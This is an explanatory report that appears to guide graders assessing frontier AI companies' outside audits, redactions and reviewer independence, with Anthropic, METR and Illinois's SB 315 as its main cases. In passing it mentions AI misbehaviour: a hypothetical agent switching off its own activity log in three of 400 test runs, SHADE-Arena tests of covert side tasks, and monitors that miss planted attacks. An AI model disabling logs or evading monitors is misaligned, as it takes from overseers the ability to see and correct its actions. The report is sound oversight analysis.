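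The nearest thing to an independent audit in the log is Anthropic's review of itself. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the tests specified in the policy, a change that on one reading required it to amend the policy as well. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, its tests weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

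Anthropic concluded that all four breaches posed minimal risk. That may be right, and few companies have published anything as candid. However, Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and then changed the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. An independent reviewer might have agreed with all of this, but could also have asked whether three days was the longest delay, or whether weak testing techniques really posed minimal risk. The self-review should therefore count towards the company's grade for transparency but not for external scrutiny.

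### The audit that Illinois will require

Independent audits will become mandatory for some companies in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the law is unique in requiring independent audits but otherwise resembles those of California and New York.

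The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, which is narrower than Skadden's description of the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. That section requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the company keeps its promises. The section also covers reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor could arguably leave it out.

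The Act settles several of the choices that Homewood and colleagues leave to companies:

- **Reviewer:** The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including through experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- **Information:** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises.
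- **Disclosure:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.
- **Timing:** The company must hire an auditor every year, though the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish.

The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and any material deviations from the rules, with reasons and recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

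The Act leaves the method mostly to the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts but are only starting to appear for frontier AI. The auditor also decides whether the company has "substantially complied", so a company could pass despite small breaches, and people could disagree about which breaches are small.

A bad audit also doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. These penalties encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. The Act doesn't require a review of whether the framework is adequate, so a company with a weak one could still pass the audit.

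Illinois won't require companies to be audited until 2028, so a grader in 2026 shouldn't give a company credit for an audit that hasn't happened. From 2028, a completed Illinois audit should count as evidence of what the company does in practice, and the published report will show graders what the auditor examined. A company that commissions a similar audit before 2028 deserves more credit than one that waits for the deadline.

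### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can both report that a company complied after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The proposed audits are broader than compliance reviews because auditors would also judge a company's practices against regulations and industry best practices. Brundage is at AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

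| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
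| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

For a compliance review, the important step is from Level 1 to Level 2. At Level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what happens and compare its policies with its paperwork. At Level 2, they spend months gathering direct evidence, repeat some of the company's tests, and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. They could then confirm, for example, that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. Any review that claims to show what staff do should therefore come close to Level 2. The minimalist review that Homewood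 and colleagues describe, which looks at charts and board minutes, would fall well short of that.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought Level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, while Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They count METR's early review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. But METR assessed an argument about risk, so its review gives little evidence about whether Anthropic followed the rest of its policy.

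The levels also help avoid the common mistake of treating a good result for one product as a good result for the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot has strong safeguards but never see an internal model with wider permissions. Results also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, when a company changes a filter or gives a model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true. If a report doesn't do this, the grader can at least note which systems it covered and what the company has changed since.

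Illinois doesn't specify an audit level. Its access rules would allow a Level 2 audit, but an auditor might try to satisfy them with less. The methods section of each published report should show whether the audit reached Level 2.

### Cost and silence

Companies may object that audits are expensive. Besides the fee, audits take up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, and some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company can save money by starting with a simpler review, appointing one person to deal with the reviewers, bringing in its lawyers early, and doing an internal review beforehand so that it isn't paying outsiders to find obvious problems.

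For the largest developers, the fee is a weak reason to skip an audit. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would take only 0.2% of the revenue of a company that just meets the Illinois threshold. Low fines may be a bigger problem. A company that skipped its first audit in Illinois would risk a penalty of at most $1 million, roughly what a Level 2 audit might have cost. Later violations carry higher fines, which makes skipping audits less attractive.

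Silence among staff is harder to fix than cost. Employees may fear retaliation or think that speaking up won't change anything. Many also stand to make money if a launch goes well or the company's value rises. Some may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the company's lawyers may worry that a record of known dangers would help someone sue for negligence.

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and clear instructions about what staff may tell reviewers. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches, although penalties could give staff another reason to hide mistakes. Anthropic already lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. These reports help the company learn about problems, but they would help an outside reviewer only if Anthropic shared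 them.

The Illinois General Assembly also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and forbids them to punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers or violations to certain people, including state and federal authorities and company managers but not the auditor. A company could close this gap by telling its staff in writing that they may speak freely to the auditor, that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent it, and that their managers won't learn who said what.

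## Judging redactions and other withheld information

From 2028, Illinois will let companies redact the audit reports they have to publish, and Anthropic already redacts its risk reports. Some of these redactions protect the public. If an auditor explains exactly how a model got past its monitors, an attacker could use the same method. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. But a company that chooses its own redactions can also remove whatever makes it look bad, and readers can't tell from a redaction why the text was removed.

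### Reasons for withholding information

Companies tend to give broad reasons for redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic said it made the cuts in its first sabotage report to protect against misuse and to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information. Almost anything inside a company could be commercially sensitive, so a grader needs narrower categories.

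| Reason | Should a grader accept it? | What the company should show |
|---|---|---|
| Detail that would help someone build a weapon | Yes | An outside specialist has read the passage and agrees that it would help an attacker |
| A security weakness | Yes, until the company fixes it | How serious the weakness is, and when the company will reconsider the cut |
| Test questions that would lose their value | Yes, for the questions only | The scores, the method and a sample question |
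| Research that could speed up rivals | Sometimes | An outsider confirms that the passage contains something a rival could use, and the company publishes what it implies about risk |
| Trade secrets | Yes, if the safety argument doesn't depend on them | An outsider confirms that it doesn't, or the company summarises the part that matters |
| Embarrassment | No | Nothing would be enough |

Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a test's answers are online, a high score may mean only that the model was trained on them. This gives developers a reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not the score.

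Research that could speed up rivals is the hardest category to judge. Unlike an ordinary trade secret, it could harm the public as well as the company if published, because every developer could improve its models faster and everyone would have less time to make them safe. But the company also profits from keeping the research secret, and a grader can't tell which motive came first. The grader can check whether the company will show the passage to people who don't compete with it, such as a government scientist who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A company worried only about rivals should be willing to do this.

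No company will say it withheld information to avoid embarrassment, so a grader has to consider whether that was the real reason. A useful sign of this is that the company has withheld a conclusion along with the details. For example, "Our monitor missed a fifth of the attacks we planted" is embarrassing, but it gives an attacker little help without a description of the attacks that worked.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a possible example. Anthropic acknowledged only in the private version that the speed-up of its research might exceed a factor of two. METR later quoted the private wording in its review. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that review but let the quotation stand, so it can't have thought the sentence very dangerous. Danger is therefore a poor explanation for leaving it out of the public report. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was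 avoiding embarrassment, since public versions also lose detail for more ordinary reasons.

### The risks of giving reviewers access

Companies also withhold information from reviewers, often on security grounds, which is a reasonable concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They don't give a separate number for reviewers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often reviews lead to leaks.

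Homewood and colleagues' main example is a breach at Capital One, an American bank. They say an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review of cloud security and later exploited it to reach the bank's sensitive data. US prosecutors said instead that a former Amazon engineer found the weakness by scanning for misconfigured accounts with a tool she had built. A jury convicted her in 2022. If the prosecutors were right, the case shows the danger of skilled insiders more than the danger of reviews.

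Attackers can also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

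Homewood and colleagues propose several safeguards for companies that let reviewers in:

- Share only the information that the review needs.
- Vet reviewers in much the same way as new employees.
- Limit each reviewer to the files for their part of the work, and log which files they open.
- Keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room, escort visitors, and check equipment in and out.

The amount of protection information gets should depend on its source. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts and process documents as low in confidentiality, board minutes and staff interviews as medium, and test results, system logs and monitoring systems as high. A reviewer can therefore check whether the right executive approved a report without seeing much sensitive information. The most valuable reviews, such as checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, carry the most risk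 because they require access to test results.

They add that a company can make its reviewers less of a target by keeping their names private. The public then can't judge whether the reviewers are competent or independent, so a grader should give little credit for an anonymous review.

Reviews can also improve security by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. Banks and cloud providers, which have a lot to lose from a leak, routinely let private firms review their security. An AI company that refuses all access on security grounds should therefore explain why it wouldn't be enough to have reviewers work in a locked room on a computer that logs their activity.

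### What the rubrics and frameworks offer

The rubrics give graders little guidance on which redactions to accept. None of Alaga and colleagues' five indicators for assurance covers cases where a company has a good reason to withhold information. SaferAI's nearest criterion, non-interference, concerns redactions to an outside reviewer's report, not to the company's own documents. Each expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel decides how much missing information matters.

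STREAM has the clearest rule, which gives credit for an unpublished detail if an independent body has seen it and vouches for it. Graders could apply the same rule to whole frameworks and risk reports. A company would then lose no marks for a redaction if an outsider confirmed that it was justified.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company weighs for itself its commercial secrets against the benefit to society of disclosing them. California's SB 53 sets stricter procedures. A company that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the original text for five years.

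Otherwise, companies' own clauses do most of the work. Microsoft promises to take care to minimise information hazards when it publishes information about its models. That is a sensible aim, but readers can't use it to tell a good cut from a bad one. xAI's clause, under which it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications, at least involves outsiders, but xAI can keep it without showing them anything. Here is a version of such a clause that an outsider could check:

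> We will mark every redaction where it occurs and give a reason. An independent reviewer will read the full text and publish an opinion on whether each redaction was justified and whether any affects our conclusions. We will reconsider every redaction after 12 months.

### Different versions for different readers

A company that withholds parts of a document can publish a summary, give governments a fuller version, and let a vetted reviewer read everything and report on what was removed. It might do this, for example, after discovering that one of its AI agents can switch off the log of its own activity, and did so in three of 400 test runs.

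| Reader | What the company shares |
|---|---|
| The public | The agent switched off its log in three of 400 runs. The company hasn't fixed the problem and has raised its estimate of the risk. It has left out the method. |
| Governments | All of the above, plus which systems are vulnerable, how to detect the behaviour, and when the company expects to fix it. |
| A vetted reviewer | Everything, including the commands that the agent used and the records of all 400 runs. |

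Officials could use their version to warn other companies without having instructions for the attack. The outside reviewer needs the full records to check that the number was three and that the company didn't leave out a worse result.

The comprehensive compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe is similar. The fuller version goes to governments, industry bodies and business customers under confidentiality agreements. Governments could then vouch for the reviews to everyone else, as they already do for some examinations of banks. However, companies may write less candidly if they expect a regulator to read the result.

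Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

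A reviewer's check of redactions can reassure other people only if the reviewer is free to describe the cuts. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers need both facts, because they can't tell whether cuts matter if they know only that a company made them.

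A reviewer can briefly state what was redacted and whether it affected the conclusions. At the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. When a reader asked about redactions after METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions. A list like this is better than a general assurance because readers can judge for themselves whether the missing material sounds important.

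### How Anthropic's cuts have held up

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports often enough to test how well this works. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions side by side and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR judged them by four criteria:

- **Scope:** What did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** Were the reasons it gave in public sound?
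- **Balance:** Did the cuts fairly weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** Did any cut bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was intact. METR found the cuts justified on balance, since publishing the details would have helped competitors and done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

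Two of the cuts did matter to METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed an estimate of how much the effective compute used in training had increased from an earlier model to Claude Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. (Effective compute is the computation a model would have needed if algorithms had stayed the same.) METR thought both cuts were appropriate but recommended a summary, and Anthropic added a note about what it had shared. METR saw the estimate but couldn't directly verify it.

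In March 2026, Anthropic made only five redactions, each with a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the reasons given for them. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. These complaints are minor, but METR could make them only because it had read the redacted passages.

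The more revealing omissions that spring were outside the passages marked as redacted. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic's report did not mark either omission, and the public learned of both facts because METR included them in its review.

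Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Yet it relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of this evidence. A grader who only counted redactions would have given this report full marks, so it is better to list the report's main claims and note which ones depend on evidence that readers can't examine.

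In 2025, the details Anthropic withheld mostly supported its case, but by October 2026 they weakened part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues read examples in the internal risk report that the public version left out, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a sound reason to hide the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But it could have published the general point the examples supported. To its credit, it let Jurkovic and colleagues publish their criticism uncut, so readers learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, though they still can't tell how much weaker.

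### The redactions of November 2026

Anthropic cut far more from the November study of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

The best argument for the redactions is that publishing the evidence could have worsened the problem METR was studying. Details of how a leading company uses AI to speed up AI research might help its rivals do the same, and a faster race would leave everyone less time for safety work. Anthropic also didn't use the redactions to hide bad news, since METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and stated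 that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. If companies had to publish everything they showed a reviewer, they would probably show reviewers much less.

The best argument against the redactions is that much of the withheld evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Other experts might reach a different conclusion but can't see the evidence, so readers lose more by relying on a trustworthy summary than they would if the evidence were clear. METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

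Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made a broader version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She pointed out that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is very young. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Accountants can check a company's books in private because they agree on how to do it, but AI evaluators have no such agreement. Cotra argues that they can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. She was writing in a personal capacity, not for METR.

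Anthropic then withheld the evidence from the UK Parliament, which doesn't compete with it. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

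Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but pointed out that it could still show the material to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. The danger of speeding up rivals is a good reason to keep the evidence off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep it from legislators who would read it in confidence. Anthropic could fairly reply that a committee of politicians isn't set up to protect technical secrets. In that case, the company could let a few members or specialist advisers read the report at its offices, or show it to the UK's AI Security Institute, which could then advise the committee. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute but didn't claim that the institute had seen the redacted evidence.

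A grader should therefore accept the cuts to the public version, with some reluctance, but mark Anthropic down for offering the committee no confidential alternative. Anthropic deserves credit for external scrutiny because it let METR see the evidence and describe what was missing. It should score lower on transparency because the public has METR's conclusion but can't examine most of the reasoning behind it.

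### Questions to ask about any redaction

1. **Did the company mark the cut?** A mark at the exact place is best, because readers then know which claims it affects. The grader should also look for claims that rely on evidence the document never shows, since these won't have a mark.
2. **Did it give a reason?** "Commercially sensitive" is too broad to be much use. "Describes a weakness in our monitoring that we have not yet fixed" reveals little and lets readers judge whether the cut makes sense.
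3. **Did an outsider read the passage?** The outsider should be independent, and free to object publicly to the cut. If nobody outside has read it, the grader should give no credit for whatever the company claims it contains.
4. **Would the passage change the conclusion?** Only someone who has read it can answer this. The grader should find out whether the missing text strengthens or weakens the company's case, and be much harder on a cut that hides a weakness.
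5. **When will the company release it?** A security weakness can become public after the company fixes it, and test questions after the company retires the test. Research that could help rivals loses its value once they have caught up. Instructions for a weapon may have to stay secret for good, and the company should be open about that.

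## Deciding whether outside scrutiny is meaningful

A company that wants credit for outside scrutiny could hire a friendly firm for a week, show it some process documents, and announce that a review took place. If a criterion covers only whether an outside review happened, this company earns the same mark as Anthropic does for letting METR spend 11 weeks studying its internal data. The weak review is also cheaper, faster and less likely to turn up anything embarrassing, so a rubric that rewards any outside review will tend to encourage weak ones.

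Graders can guard against this by asking six questions about every review:

1. **Independence:** Could the reviewer deliver bad news without losing money, business or access?
2. **Access:** Did the reviewer see the evidence that would have shown the company was wrong?
3. **Competence:** Would the reviewer have recognised a problem in that evidence?
4. **Scope:** Did the review cover the claim that the company uses it to support?
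5. **Freedom to publish:** Could the reviewer tell the public what it found, in its own words?
6. **Consequence:** Did anyone have to respond to the findings?

### Independence

An auditor wants to keep a large client, and a small auditor may depend on one client for much of its income. Homewood and colleagues warn that this can lead to overly positive reviews, and that the conflict of interest gets worse if the company also buys consulting or model testing from the auditor. But an auditor also has reason to protect its reputation, because companies usually want an auditor that other people trust.

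The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that they choose and pay. Audit teams need relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings at most plants, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

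Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly moved half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could get | A central pool, at a flat fee that covered the work |
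| Rechecks | Very little oversight | A 20% chance of an unannounced check by a technical agency |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, from the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower |
| Pollution from the plants | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. The plants also cut their emissions, and the dirtiest plants cut them most.

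The comparison with AI has limits. Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A technician can repeat a chimney reading, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. Randomly assigning reviewers would also be harder with a dozen developers and a handful of qualified reviewers, many of whom already work with the companies.

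Still, a grader can take two lessons from Gujarat. First, the same people reported differently when their incentives changed, so a reviewer's good reputation doesn't make up for poor terms of engagement. Second, at least part of an AI review can be rechecked. Another team could repeat a random sample of the tests, or trace some of the same approvals, without telling the first team which ones it would pick.

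### Who pays AI reviewers

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether each outside tester had financial or governance ties to them, or a material commercial dependency on them. OpenAI said that the US and UK government institutes and METR had none of these. For Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio, it ruled out only governance ties, which suggests that these three have a financial relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI also gives all its assessors free credits to run its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive.

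Google DeepMind said that it pays testers, that the payments are "in no way conditional on the conclusions they reach", and that it checks each tester's independence beforehand. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's answer is more useful to a grader because it shows which results came from a tester with a financial tie.

METR says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", and it doesn't take donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its earlier policy was less strict. Barnes, who heads METR, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR does use significant amounts of free model access from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It is funded by donations and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around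 $71 million in six months, so no single company could cut off its funding.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view, that companies should pay evaluators a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from the organisations Apollo evaluates. Apollo also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. This is reasonable, since few professions could grow on donations alone. But a ban on result-based fees doesn't solve the problem in Gujarat, where a plant had no need to tie the fee to the result because it could hire a more agreeable auditor the next year.

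A reviewer can lose access as well as money. METR's reviews depend on confidential evidence, and a company that disliked one review could refuse to cooperate with the next. Some groups depend less on companies' cooperation. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence. A grader should therefore find out whether the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

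METR's reviews pass this test, though a grader should note that METR gets free access and depends on companies' goodwill. A firm fails if the company it reviews picks it each year, pays it, and is its biggest consulting client. Some cases fall in between, because the evaluation firms that know frontier models best are often the ones companies already pay to test them. Adding such a firm to a compliance review makes the review team more competent but somewhat less independent. The company should at least disclose the testing contract and its rough size.

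### Access

Casper and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument about access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only query a model and read its answers. Casper and colleagues think auditors also need access to the model's inner workings, such as its weights, and to information about how the company trained and deployed it. Access to the inner workings lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, retrain the model to see what it is capable of, and look for the causes of its behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a digital-rights nonprofit, cites the paper for the point that information about training and deployment is essential for rigorous independent evaluation.

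An auditor who sends 10,000 harmful requests and gets 10,000 refusals has learned how the model responds to those requests, but not whether an attacker with a better prompt would succeed, whether the model recognised that it was being tested, or whether the company found worse behaviour in its own tests.

By this standard, companies haven't given their outside testers very much. The Future of Life Institute offered five levels of access in its survey:

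1. the ordinary model, with its filters on;
2. the model with its filters off;
3. a version without training to refuse harmful requests;
4. the ability to retrain the model;
5. direct access to its weights or internal activity.

OpenAI and Meta reported that the highest level of access any tester got before release was the third, and Google DeepMind reported that it was the second. OpenAI also shared the model's visible reasoning with testers who needed it. All of this is still black-box access, although with fewer safeguards on the model.

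Later experience supports Casper and colleagues most clearly on the value of information about training and deployment. METR learned that a scan of the training environments had partly failed, and that Anthropic was less sure of its research speed than its public report implied. It learned both from Anthropic's documents and staff, not from questioning a model. METR's reviews provide much less evidence about the value of access to weights. OpenAI's embedded assessments may provide better evidence because they involve Goodfire and Transluce, which specialise in studying the internal workings of models.

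The grader should match the access outsiders get to the claim they are checking, and ask which document, log or test would have exposed a false claim. The argument for deep access is about audits of models. An auditor who only needs to know whether the chief executive approved a risk report can learn nothing from the weights. Deep access also raises security concerns, especially over weights, but these are a weaker objection because outsiders can work on the company's premises, as OpenAI's assessors do.

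Testers also need to run a model enough times to catch rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tester limited to 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers get, but still capped their usage. Companies should also say whether they keep testers' prompts, because a developer could use them, even accidentally, to train a model to do well on the same tests. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log them, while OpenAI offers not to keep them if a tester asks and it is technically feasible.

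METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report passes the access test because METR saw internal materials and interviewed key employees. METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic fails the test, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude", partly because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

### Competence

An honest reviewer with full access can still miss a problem if they lack the relevant expertise. An accounting firm, for example, could confirm that a company ran its cyberattack tests on schedule without realizing that the tests were too easy. The firm's review would fail on expertise if the company cited it as evidence that its model was below a danger threshold, but it would pass if the question were whether the board had approved the release.

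For technical claims, the grader can consider the expertise of the people who did the review. SecureBio, for example, has virologists who have designed tests of laboratory skill, so it is well placed to judge a company's biological tests. The grader can also check whether the reviewer has published its methods and whether it has ever found anything wrong. METR has repeatedly criticised the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing with their conclusions about risk, which is good evidence that it can spot a weak argument. If a reviewer has given clean reports to all ten of its clients, it is more likely that the reviews were lax than that all ten clients were excellent.

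Nobody has settled what a qualified AI auditor needs to know. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the assurance field fragmented and its efforts "largely ad hoc". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the main challenges for the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that even experts struggle to measure what they want to. For now, a grader should give credit for experience with the kind of claim being checked, and be wary of general titles like "AI auditor".

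### Scope

Some outside work supports a company's testing rather than scrutinizing it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes an arrangement called supplementation, in which outsiders add expertise or labor to a company's own tests. The Forum says this is less about evaluating claims that a model is safe. Supplementation can greatly improve the tests, but people who helped design them are poorly placed to judge them afterwards.

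A company can also cite a review of one thing as evidence for another. Suppose it hires biologists to help write its test questions, and later says it "worked with independent experts to assess the safety" of the model. Even if the biologists did good work, nobody independent assessed the model, so the review fails on scope. METR's review of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's August 2026 report passes because METR named the section and gave a date for the models its conclusion covered. The same review would fail if Anthropic used it to support a claim about bioweapons.

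The grader should also check that the model under review is the one the company released. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the summary in the model card hadn't mentioned them. The changes may well have been harmless, but the card should have mentioned them, even in a single sentence, so that readers could ask about them.

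### Freedom to publish

One of SaferAI's criteria is non-interference, a company's commitment to let outside reviewers write and publish their findings without suppression. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% on it.

This is the easiest of the six tests to pass, since it takes one paragraph in a framework. Companies are understandably reluctant to give up control of a report before they know its contents. But letting them veto a finished report distorts the public record, even if every published review is honest. If reviewers complete ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones, the public will see eight reviews, only two of them critical.

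Practice is slightly better than the zeros indicate. OpenAI told the Institute that testers can publish freely about a model once it is public, if they test the public version themselves. Results from before the release fall under a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also decides what appears in its system cards, although it lets testers check its summaries for accuracy first. It noted that METR had published its own report after such a review.

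Google DeepMind's arrangement for Gemini 3.1 Pro fails the test. The company publishes its own high-level summary of what testers found and has the final say over the wording, so readers can't tell whether a tester would have stated the findings more strongly. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic comes much closer to passing, because METR wrote the report itself and could tell readers that important evidence was missing.

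Sometimes the reviewer, not the company, chooses to keep findings private. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer not to publish their full findings. The grader can give partial credit in such cases if the reviewer confirms that it was free to speak. For full marks, the company should agree to the terms before the review begins, including a short list of permitted reasons for redaction and a deadline for its comments.

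### Consequence

The old audits in Gujarat had little effect partly because nobody acted on them. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and only skimmed them. Industry went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up. Once the readings became more accurate, plants had a reason to worry about them, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Duflo and colleagues think this is why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most.

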